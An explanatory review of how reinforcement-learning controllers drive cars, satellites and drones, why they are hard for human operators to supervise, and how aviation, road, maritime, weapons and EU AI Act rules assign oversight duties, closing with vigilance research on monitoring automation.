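# Human Oversight of Vehicles Controlled by Deep Reinforcement Learning: What the Operator Must Do and Can Do

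## How a learned controller drives a vehicle, and where people oversee it

Deep reinforcement learning (RL) trains a neural network by trial and error. The network chooses actions, a scoring rule gives each result a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the network to increase the reward. Engineers have trained controllers this way for cars, aircraft, spacecraft, drones and balloons. A human operator usually remains responsible for the vehicle and may have to watch the controller, respond to its prompts or take over from it. How well the operator can do this depends on how the controller behaves and where the operator sits.

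### A car that learns to keep its lane

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) were the first to use deep RL to teach a full-sized car to follow a lane. They used a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle, on a 250-metre stretch of private road.

At each step the controller received a state, made up of one image from a forward camera and the car's speed and steering angle. It returned an action, made up of a steering angle and a target speed. The policy, the rule that turns states into actions, was a small neural network that started from random values, and nobody programmed into it what a lane is. The reward was forward speed, and every attempt ended when the safety driver, a person on board with a full set of controls, took over. The total reward for an attempt therefore amounts to the distance the car covers before the driver takes over. This reward was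 unusual because, in the work that *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) covers, lane-keeping rewards almost always depend on the distance from the centre line, which somebody has to locate first.

Training searches for the policy π that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Kendall and colleagues used γ = 0.9, which gives a reward ten steps ahead about a third of the weight of an immediate one. Their algorithm trains two networks side by side. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after action a in state s. The actor is the policy itself. After each attempt the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds on 250 rounds of adjustment. Each round moved the critic's estimate closer to r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), the reward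 just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′, and moved the actor towards actions with higher estimates. During training the software also added random noise to the actions, because a car that always does the same thing never finds out whether something else works better. More varied noise covers more situations but is harder for the safety driver to anticipate.

Using raw camera images, the car trained for 35 attempts over 37 minutes and then needed one intervention on the 250-metre route. A version that first compressed the images trained for 11 attempts over 15 minutes and then needed no interventions. For comparison, a car that drove straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 interventions.

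That result is modest, since it comes from one short road at no more than 10 km/h, but it shows how supervision can shape what a car learns. Only the safety driver's interventions defined bad driving during training. If the driver had tolerated driving on the verge, the car would have learned to drive there. In simulation, the team found that ending attempts conservatively led to a better policy. They also point out that interventions become rarer as the agent improves, which leaves less to learn from.

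Kendall and colleagues used a simulator only to choose their training settings. Many other projects train the policy itself in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and then transfer it to the real vehicle. For this training to work, the simulated traffic has to react to the controller. The robotaxi company Waymo, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), compares replaying recorded traffic to stepping into a video, because the other cars move but ignore what the controller does. The simulated physics will also be slightly wrong, so engineers deliberately vary it, hoping that the real car falls within the range. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) varies a car's mass, air drag, engine torque, engine inertia and tyre grip.

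Outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for how closely its simulator matches the road. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports a 99.7% "realism score" for the simulator built by Waabi, another self-driving company. Waabi calculated the score using its own method, and its competitors don't share a similar measurement.

### Why such a policy is hard to supervise

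The 4.2 kg satellite InnoCube carries both a learned controller and a conventional one, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained an RL policy in simulation to point the satellite by spinning its internal wheels. InnoCube's default controller is a formula that calculates torque from two terms, one that grows with the pointing error and one that opposes rotation. Engineers weighted each term by hand, and anyone with the formula can work out what the satellite will do if the error doubles. The learned controller is a file of about 105 kilobytes of network weights, which the satellite's software uses as a black box that turns sensor readings into torques.

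Few pilots or drivers have ever read a control law, but they can use a manual written by someone who has. The maker of a conventional autopilot can state what it does at a given speed and where it stops working. The maker of a learned policy has to find this out by testing, so the manual can cover only the conditions that the tests happened to include.

The lane-keeping network also has no named modes. An aircraft autopilot has modes such as altitude hold, and the cockpit displays which one is active. Pilots do lose track of the active mode, but they can look up what it will do next. The lane-keeping network uses the same weights on a straight, on a bend and when the vehicle drifts towards the verge, and it gives no signal when the situation changes.

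A policy on its own also doesn't show a plan. It outputs the next steering angle and then the one after that. Engineers can add a display of the plan, but letting a person change the plan takes separate engineering. Tesla added such a display in November 2026 in version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its driver-assistance system. The screen now shows where the car is about to turn or park. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, describes a tester who could see which parking space the car had picked but couldn't change it by tapping a different one. He had to switch to manual driving, select the other space and re-engage the system.

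Engineers worry most about distribution shift, when the vehicle meets conditions unlike those it was trained on. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to do well between the cases they trained on and fail beyond them. A conventional autopilot also has limits, but its designers specified many of them as numbers, so it can disconnect with a warning when a reading crosses one. A network outputs a steering angle in the same form whether the lane is dry or covered in snow. Unless engineers build a separate detector, the operator's first sign of trouble is the way the vehicle moves.

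Small errors can also carry a vehicle into situations unlike those its controller was trained on. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, describe this for imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded human actions. A slight drift leads to a state that no demonstration covers, where the policy may have no good action, and the drift grows. RL reduces this weakness because the learner practises recovering from its own mistakes, though it practises only on those that occur in training.

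A learned controller can sometimes work despite distribution shift. In orbit, the InnoCube satellite's wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after start-up, and their speed readings jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The simulation had included neither fault, but the controller still brought the satellite to its target once the wheels responded. Its builders learned this by flying it. An operator on the ground could not have known beforehand which unfamiliar conditions the policy would handle.

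Retraining a controller can make an operator's experience with it out of date. Djebko and colleagues first flew a version trained without any limit on how fast the satellite could turn. They later trained it further with penalties for abrupt changes of torque and for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, a threshold the satellite's operators had recommended. The retrained controller flew differently, although the satellite and the task were the same.

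Drivers get such changes by download. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reproduces release notes in which Tesla announces less tailgating, more "decisiveness" in choosing parking spots and changes to how the car stops at yellow lights. The notes don't say how large these changes are, and a driver who had learned when to expect a late stop has to learn again. Updates change conventional software too, but its maker can usually identify the altered rule. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat validation of new weights before release as a requirement. Such validation tests the controller but doesn't update the operator's expectations.

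### Four places for the operator

A person can oversee a vehicle from on board, by controlling or advising it remotely, or by supervising a fleet. Designs vary, and one person may switch between these roles during a shift, but the powers of each role are usually as follows.

| Position | What the person sees | What the person can command | What the person can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board (safety pilot or safety driver) | The road or sky directly, the vehicle's motion, any display of its plans | Full steering and braking, or full flight controls | Any action, at once, by taking the controls |
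| Remote control (remote pilot or remote driver) | Camera pictures and instrument readings, late by the delay of the data link (its latency) | Steering, braking or flight over the link | Any action, if the link holds and the delay leaves time |
| Remote advice (remote assistant) | Whatever the vehicle sends with its request | An answer, a suggested path, information about the scene | Very little: the vehicle's own system keeps control |
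| Fleet supervision (fleet supervisor) | Status and alerts for several vehicles, with a closer look at one | Priorities, routes, an order to stop or return | A trip or a mission, seldom a single movement |

A person on board has the strongest veto. In the 2018 lane-keeping car, the safety driver could end the automation by touching the brake, throttle or steering, switching the mode off, or pressing an emergency stop. A Tesla owner using FSD has the same role without being employed as a test driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety file in support of European approval, assigns the driver full responsibility for watching the road and intervening, while a camera and steering sensors check that the driver is attentive. If the driver doesn't respond to warnings, the car slows to a stop. The veto is less useful at higher speeds because the car travels farther while the driver reacts. In one second,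 a car covers less than 3 metres at 10 km/h and about 30 metres at 110 km/h.

A distant operator may have only limited control, as the ground crew of the InnoCube satellite did. In the early tests, they could command the satellite only while it passed over the ground station, for about 12 minutes at most. They chose the target direction, set limits and could load a different network, but they did not control the wheels. Once the satellite could run stored commands, experiments of up to 15 minutes ran unsupervised.

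Because people take time to intervene, engineers often leave the fastest veto to run-time assurance, a separate, simpler program that overrides a controller near a safety limit. On the InnoCube satellite, it shuts the learned controller down if, for example, the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second, and an operator must then reset the system. This works because the satellite can tumble safely with its wheels idle and still collect enough sunlight. A car on a motorway has no equivalent safe state, so its backup system must do more than shut the controller down. Waymo runs an on-board validation layer that checks every path its driving model proposes against physical constraints and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based and says it incorporates techniques such as RL, which makes it less simple than textbook run-time assurance and presumably harder for a person to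 predict.

### Which vehicles RL controls today

A reinforcement learning (RL) policy can control a vehicle in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 application papers and describes policies that issue thrust or torque directly, policies that adjust a conventional controller, and policies that only choose the next task. Most of the evidence came from simulation. The review found only two demonstrations in orbit, one on the InnoCube satellite and one on Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station. InnoCube's first learned manoeuvre, on October 30, 2025, took 114 seconds to bring the satellite within one degree of its target.

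RL agents have flown the X-62A (a modified F-16) and Saab's Gripen E fighter, both with safety pilots on board. Researchers at the University of Zurich reported in 2023 that their RL-trained racing drone had beaten three human champions. Balloons, which steer by changing height to catch a different wind, have a longer research record. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) cites a *Nature* paper on RL navigation in the stratosphere and another whose title reports a successful controller for an outdoor balloon.

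The largest road experiment took place in November 2022. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reports that Jang and colleagues put RL-based controllers on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville to smooth stop-and-go traffic. A policy can do this job with limited control of the car. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a variant that chooses only the set speed of the car's adaptive cruise control and leaves the acceleration to ordinary software.

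Commercial cars are harder to classify because their controllers can mix three methods. Engineers can write code that finds the lane markings and steers by them, train a network to imitate human drivers, or use RL to train it through practice and rewards. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the industry's move from hand-written pipelines to "end-to-end" networks, which map sensor input to driving actions. These networks can be trained by imitation or RL, so the label doesn't identify the training method. As of early 2025, *V-Max* (2025) described imitation as the dominant method in autonomous driving and RL's adoption as limited.

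Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company's driving model gains experience in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A separate model, the Critic, helps evaluate the driving. Waymo also trains on improved versions of real drives that the Critic has flagged. It compresses large "teacher" models into smaller "student" models that fit on the car, so the controller on the road is partly a product of RL and partly a copy of another network.

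Tesla replaced hand-written driving commands with an end-to-end network for city streets during 2024 and for highways that September, Fortune (2025) reported. Its *Article 39* file describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". The release notes for version 14.3, from April 2026, add an upgraded "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training, with harder examples and extra rewards for handling small animals. Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026) shows the same RL entry in the August notes. Both descriptions would fit if Tesla trains by imitation first and then refines with RL, a common approach, but Tesla does not state the order. Kendall now runs Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* introduces his approach as end-to-end neural networks, so the role of RL is unclear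 from that description.

Waymo's two posts and Tesla's release notes do not disclose the reward function, how much of the training uses RL, or which driving habits RL produced. Waymo also does not say whether RL is applied to the teacher models, the student models or both. So when one of these cars brakes oddly, an outsider, including the driver behind the wheel, cannot tell whether the habit came from a reward, a human example or a line of code.

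## What laws and operating rules require of the operator

The law must assign responsibility for a car's odd braking even when nobody outside the company can trace the cause. Legislators and regulators rarely mention reinforcement learning. They mostly assign duties according to what a vehicle does, so an RL policy usually falls under the same rules as any other automation.

Some of these rules require the operator to watch continuously and intervene unprompted, which assumes that people can stay attentive to a machine that seldom fails. Other rules let the operator do something else until the vehicle signals for help, which assumes that the vehicle can detect its own problems in time. A learned policy needs a separate detector to do this.

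### In the air

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight whether or not they are handling the controls. ICAO has extended this principle to drones. The operating company designates a remote pilot in command, who is responsible for conducting the flight safely. New ICAO standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft were due to apply from 26 November 2026. ICAO based them on the assumption that a pilot can intervene, and left fully autonomous aircraft out of that work.

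In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates small commercial drones under Part 107 of its rules. The remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a network of visual observers must keep the drone in uninterrupted view unless the FAA grants a waiver. One person also needs a waiver to fly two drones at once. This is the strictest duty to watch in the civil rules, and it allows no takeover time because the pilot is supposed to be paying attention throughout the flight.

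The FAA's proposed Part 108, which covers routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, would drop the remote pilot in command and move responsibility from the pilot to the company. A flight coordinator would oversee flights and could step in, and an operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) lists safety, compliance and the adequacy of staff training among the supervisor's duties. The proposal would also cap some fleets, for example at 100 active drones for a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval.

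The proposed Part 108 rule would also shift some of the work of avoiding collisions to crewed aircraft. Those that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in certain circumstances, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA reopened comments on that provision in January 2026. The final rule has been under White House review since 10 July, and the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue it.

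The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to addressing learned controllers directly. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts applications by how much control the human keeps. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems work with one, either in "cooperation", where the division of tasks is fixed in advance, or in "collaboration", where human and machine share an understanding of the situation and can revise the plan together. The lane-keeping and satellite policies described earlier could neither share such an understanding nor revise a plan with a person. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA followed it with a formal proposal in November 2025, so its work on human oversight is well advanced for supervised networks, such as one that recognises runways, but much less so for controllers trained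 by reinforcement learning.

### On the road

Most road rules take their terms from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International that describes levels of automation but is not itself a law. At level 2, the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the system drives, and a "fallback-ready user" must respond to a request to intervene. At level 4, the system can reach a safe stop without human help.

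At level 3, the fallback-ready user must be receptive but does not have to monitor. J3016 illustrates the difference with a telephone, which a person can notice ringing without having watched it. The user must also notice some failures that come without any request from the system, such as an obvious mechanical fault. Under J3016, the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request, but the exact time is left for others to set.

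UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, at speeds of up to 130 km/h since a 2023 amendment. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand, a warning that must grow more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once.

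The driver must also stay awake. At least every 30 seconds, the car must detect two or more signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movement. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. The sensors can establish that the driver is awake and moving, but not that the driver knows what the surrounding traffic is doing, and measured takeover times depend heavily on that knowledge.

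Regulation 157 leaves liability to national law. Under German law, a driver using such a system may turn away from the traffic but must take over without delay when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the system no longer fits the conditions. The second requirement can turn a duty to respond into a duty to watch, because a court can later consider what the driver should have noticed while lawfully looking elsewhere.

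In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a broader regulation, the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Members adopted identical rules under two separate agreements, and a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects them to enter into force in January 2027. The regulation is numbered 185 in papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs. When a police officer is directing traffic, a British drafting proposal from April 2026 would let one type of system hand control to a fallback user, and would let manufacturers use remote intervention or allow the officer to drive.

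Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the person in the driving seat. A "user-in-charge" is someone who sits where they could drive but isn't driving. While an authorised system is in control, they are immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. This immunity ends when the time allowed for responding to a transition demand runs out. The Act doesn't specify this period in seconds, but it must be long enough for the user to take control, and the car must cope safely if nobody does.

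An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for the driving instead. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act doesn't set how many vehicles one employee may oversee. Under separate legislation from 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to bring the full regime into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet had to decide how much time is enough.

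A 2021 German law created the role of technical supervisor for driverless vehicles in approved areas. The supervisor works remotely and doesn't steer. When the vehicle can't continue within the rules, it proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor assesses and either approves or declines. The supervisor must also switch the vehicle off when it signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers when it stops in a minimal risk condition. The law doesn't require constant monitoring or set a number of vehicles per supervisor. It is written for vehicles that can describe their problem and propose a workable answer, which a learned policy can't do on its own. The vehicle's keeper is strictly liable for damage and must also insure the supervisor, whom an injured party can still sue for negligence.

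California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They cover systems at J3016 levels 3 to 5, so the owner of a car with a level 2 driver-assistance system is legally just a driver. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out three roles for people who oversee test vehicles.

A test driver sits behind the wheel, must supervise the car and the road, and must be able to take over "immediately". The driver must also know the limitations of the technology and be able to drive safely in any conditions the vehicle can reasonably be expected to encounter. Traffic law binds the driver personally even while the software is driving. For a learned controller, knowing its limitations is the hardest requirement to meet, because part of the driver's job is to help find them. The regulations partly allow for this by requiring training that matches the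 driver's experience to the maturity of the system.

A remote driver needs a permit, a clean record and three years with a valid licence, and the company must describe how it will prevent fatigue. A remote assistant needs only an ordinary licence and certification for each type of request. Assistants must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it there, which gives them more power over the vehicle than their title suggests. But they need to know when a stop is necessary, and the rules don't require any individual assistant to watch a vehicle continuously. The company must have a "system and process" for monitoring the vehicle and its data link, which could be mostly software.

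These rules require remote staff to respond to calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, but set no other response time for them, including for answering the vehicle. A company testing without a driver must report the average and maximum latency of its link and explain how it tested that operations can tolerate the delay. It must also describe how it decides how many assistants to have on hand, but the DMV sets no ratio. In his 2026 inquiry, Senator Edward Markey asked the companies about their remote staff.

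Police in California can now send a notice to the manufacturer when a car in autonomous mode breaks a traffic law. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes this as citing the company for a moving violation. The notices began on 1 July 2026, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). In a test car, the person behind the wheel also has a legal duty.

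### At sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and took effect on 1 July, but is not mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version.

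The code annexed to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) keeps the role of ship's master and makes one human master responsible at any given time, in every mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land if nobody is on board, but should be on the ship if anyone else is. Masters can take turns during a voyage, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility.

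The code combines both kinds of duty. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, and should do so without risk to the outcome. The code also calls for a proper watch, with duties designed to keep people attentive. Yet it also provides for "ample time" and enough information to build up situation awareness, which someone who was already fully aware of the situation wouldn't need. The code doesn't specify how long "ample time" is. It might be many minutes on the open sea but far less in a crowded strait.

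The code also does not limit how many ships one person may supervise. A centre with several ships needs a separate manning document for each and a plan for sharing out the watch, which each flag state concerned must approve. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, its approval may need to be reviewed. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. Staffing therefore depends on how many ships could have emergencies at the same time, and a fleet running the same learned policy might well meet the same unfamiliar conditions on the same day.

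Several of the technical provisions would be difficult for a neural network to meet. Under these provisions, software should be transparent and explainable for all decision-making processes, and each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within the conditions it was designed for. Detecting unfamiliar conditions is still the weak point of learned controllers, and a flag state that took the explainability provision literally could refuse most of them. There should also be a separate override that is simple to use, independent of the navigation system and immediate in effect, which ordinary engineering can provide.

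### Weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its drafters let the appropriate level depend on the weapon and its use. The directive doesn't require a human to approve each strike, although people often read it that way.

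The directive requires, for what it calls operator-supervised weapons, that an operator can intervene and stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, including after a system failure. Controls must be understandable to trained operators and show the system's status. The directive sets no time limit or maximum number of weapons per operator. Those who authorise or operate a weapon remain bound by the law of war. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover an RL agent that only manoeuvres an unarmed fighter jet, though it could cover the same agent as part of a weapon.

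### The EU AI Act and vehicles

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed general statement of what human oversight should consist of. A provider must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and detect anomalies
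- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 sets no takeover time and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee.

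The AI Act is unusual in writing a psychological finding, automation bias, into law, but it only requires that operators be enabled to stay aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. They also doubt that an awareness requirement is easy to enforce. It is hard to see how an inspector would check awareness, and a training slide on automation bias might satisfy the text without making the operator's shift any less monotonous.

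Article 14 doesn't apply directly to most vehicles, because Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain EU safety laws from nearly all of the Act. Those laws include the type-approval rules for cars, the marine equipment directive and, for some aircraft including drones, the civil aviation regulation. The Act instead amends these laws to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes future technical rules on AI safety components. This is a weaker duty than applying the requirements, and it falls on the Commission rather than the carmaker. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

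The EU AI Act lists safety components used in managing road traffic as high-risk. A learned controller that sets speed limits on a European motorway could therefore fall under Article 14, even though the cars following those limits would not.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

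### The duties compared

| Text and role | Watch continuously? | Respond when asked? | Time allowed | Vehicles per person | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO: remote pilot in command | Implied by command of the flight | Yes | None stated | Not addressed here | The pilot, with the operating company |
| FAA Part 107: remote pilot in command | Yes, by sight, with or through observers | Not the model | None | One, unless waived | The pilot |
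| FAA Part 108 (proposed): flight coordinator | Oversees flights, not by sight | Yes | None stated | Caps on some fleets | Mainly the company |
| EASA machine-learning guidance: user | Depends on level | Depends on level | No general figure | No general figure | Existing aviation law |
| J3016 level 3: fallback-ready user | No | Yes, and to evident failures | At least several seconds | Not addressed | Not a legal text |
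| UN Regulation 157: driver | No, but must stay available | Yes | Normally at least 10 seconds | One | National law |
| UK 2024 Act: user-in-charge | No | Yes | Long enough to take control | One | Authorised entity, until the transition period ends |
| UK 2024 Act: licensed operator | Must detect problems, method open | Yes | None in the Act | None in the Act | Operator for oversight, authorised entity for driving |
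| Germany: technical supervisor | No | Yes | No general figure | None set | Keeper, and the supervisor if negligent |
| California DMV: test driver | Yes | Yes | "Immediately" | One | Driver and manufacturer |
| California DMV: remote assistant | Company monitors vehicle and link | Yes | 30 seconds for emergency calls only | Company decides | Manufacturer receives the notice |
| IMO: master and remote operators | Yes, a watch | Yes | "Ample time" | None set | Master for safe operation, liability unsettled |
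| Directive 3000.09: weapon operator | Depends on the weapon | Must be able to intervene | Before unacceptable damage | None set | Commanders and operators, under the law of war |
| EU AI Act, Article 14: overseer | Must be able to monitor | Must be able to intervene | None | None | Provider and deployer |

Of these texts, only Regulation 157 gives a figure for how long a person has to take over a moving vehicle. Nearly all the firm limits on vehicles per person apply where the person sits in the vehicle or keeps it in sight. For remote supervision, where the limit matters most commercially, the texts mostly use words such as "sufficient" or "ample", or don't address the question. Regulators may have good reasons for this, since a balloon and a robotaxi need different staffing and a fixed ratio would soon go out of date. As a result, though, the company proposing a ratio usually also produces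 the evidence for it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, both of which involved conventional automation. Commentators have applied the idea to the prosecution of the safety driver after the 2018 Tempe crash.

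Elish describes how people assign blame after an accident. A statute can't settle that by itself, but some of the rules above make the outcome she describes more likely than others do. California's test driver must take over immediately from software whose failures nobody has fully identified. An IMO master on land is responsible at all times for a ship whose navigation policy they may be unable to inspect, and whose behaviour may have changed with the last update.

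The case for naming a responsible person anyway is that otherwise there may be nobody to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines which learn can behave in ways nobody controls well enough to deserve the blame. Shipping regulators faced a similar problem in practice. According to gCaptain, the issues left unresolved by the IMO's earlier review included the master's legal role, the responsibilities of remote operators and liability for autonomous decisions. gCaptain explains that the IMO's code keeps a designated master, which ensures that someone holds command when there is no officer on the bridge. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* also emphasises that the master keeps overall responsibility even from shore.

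Someone must answer for the vehicle, but that doesn't mean it should be the person at the screen. Britain holds a named company responsible for the driving and gives the user-in-charge immunity, while Germany makes the vehicle's keeper pay damages and insure the supervisor. Both arrangements give a victim someone to pursue without treating the person on duty as if they had controlled the steering. The drawbacks are that a large company can absorb a fine that would deter an individual, and that an employee with nothing at stake may be slower to object to an unsafe trip.

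Holding an individual responsible is easier to defend when that person has power before anything goes wrong. Under the IMO code, the navigation system shouldn't be able to use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. A master who can refuse a route through a crowded strait has real control over the risk, even if they could do little in the last ten seconds before a collision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, similarly requires that at least one person involved understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. For a learned controller, that person is more likely to be among those who tested and approved it than among those who monitor it.

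## Laboratory experiments on watching automation for long periods

Most of the rules above still rely on somebody watching the controller. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people keep watch like this, almost always using conventional automation or a simple display.

The classic statement of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to check that the automation is working and to take over when it isn't.

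Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automation. She wrote that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens, so watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and an alarm has to do it. But then someone must notice when the alarm fails. The operator also has no good standard to check against, because if the computer has the job because it decides better than a person, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

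Automation also erodes the skills and knowledge an operator needs to take over. Manual skills, especially timing, fade without practice. Learning what the process is currently doing takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but an operator who must act at once doesn't have that time. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, a lane-keeping policy could mask a slowly deflating tyre by steering gradually harder against the pull to keep the car in its lane.

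Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but many people have since quoted it as a finding. Designers have done little to solve the problem, as the title of a later review, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), suggests. Experiments support some of her predictions much better than others.

### Missing rare signals

The half-hour limit goes back to research on wartime radar. *Workload Transition*, a volume from the US National Research Council, describes how airborne observers over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more U-boats on their screens as a watch went on, despite their training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer step round a blank dial once a second. They had to press a key whenever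 it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28% in each later one.

Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end, so "impossible" is too strong. Most of the decline came early, and detection then levelled off. But even the 16% of signals they missed while fresh could be far too many for someone overseeing a vehicle.

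In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether the same thing happens in an automated car. Participants sat in a simulated one for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. They rated the task as demanding and stressful.

The three researchers then ran a larger version with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students. The simulated car held its lane at 60 mph in fog as it passed cars waiting at junctions. About one in 19 of these stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and the driver had to press a button on seeing one. Each car was visible for about a third of a second. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) puts the decline in this experiment at up to 21% over the 40 minutes. As with Mackworth's clock, the measurable drop came between the first and second ten minutes.

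Participants also pressed the button less often for harmless cars as the drive went on. This suggests that part of the decline came from a growing reluctance to press rather than a failure to see the hazards. Dangerous cars were rarer than in the practice drive, where they made up one in ten, so participants may have been adjusting to the lower rate. That adjustment is reasonable, but on a real road it would still mean that drivers fail to respond to more hazards.

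In Rice University's *Warning* (2019), Greenlee says that drivers must stay alert until automated systems are completely reliable, and that the research clearly shows this "is not happening". That is a fair reading of the experiment, but the task was only partly like driving. Participants had to judge a car every two or four seconds, whereas someone supervising a real car on a motorway may go for hours without a comparable decision. The simulated hazards also all looked alike, and the experimenters had shown participants what to look for, while the safety driver of a learned controller often can't know what its next mistake will look like.

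Researchers have long disagreed about why detection falls. Some think people get bored and their minds wander, while others think the task is so demanding that it exhausts them. Grier (2003) favours the second explanation, describing vigilance as effortful attention rather than mindlessness. The experiment with 60 drivers also supports it, since people did worse when cars came twice as often or appeared unpredictably on either side. But even the easier version required 15 judgements a minute, so the experiment is limited evidence about someone who has almost nothing to judge. The dispute matters for design because extra duties might help a bored driver but make an exhausted one perform worse.

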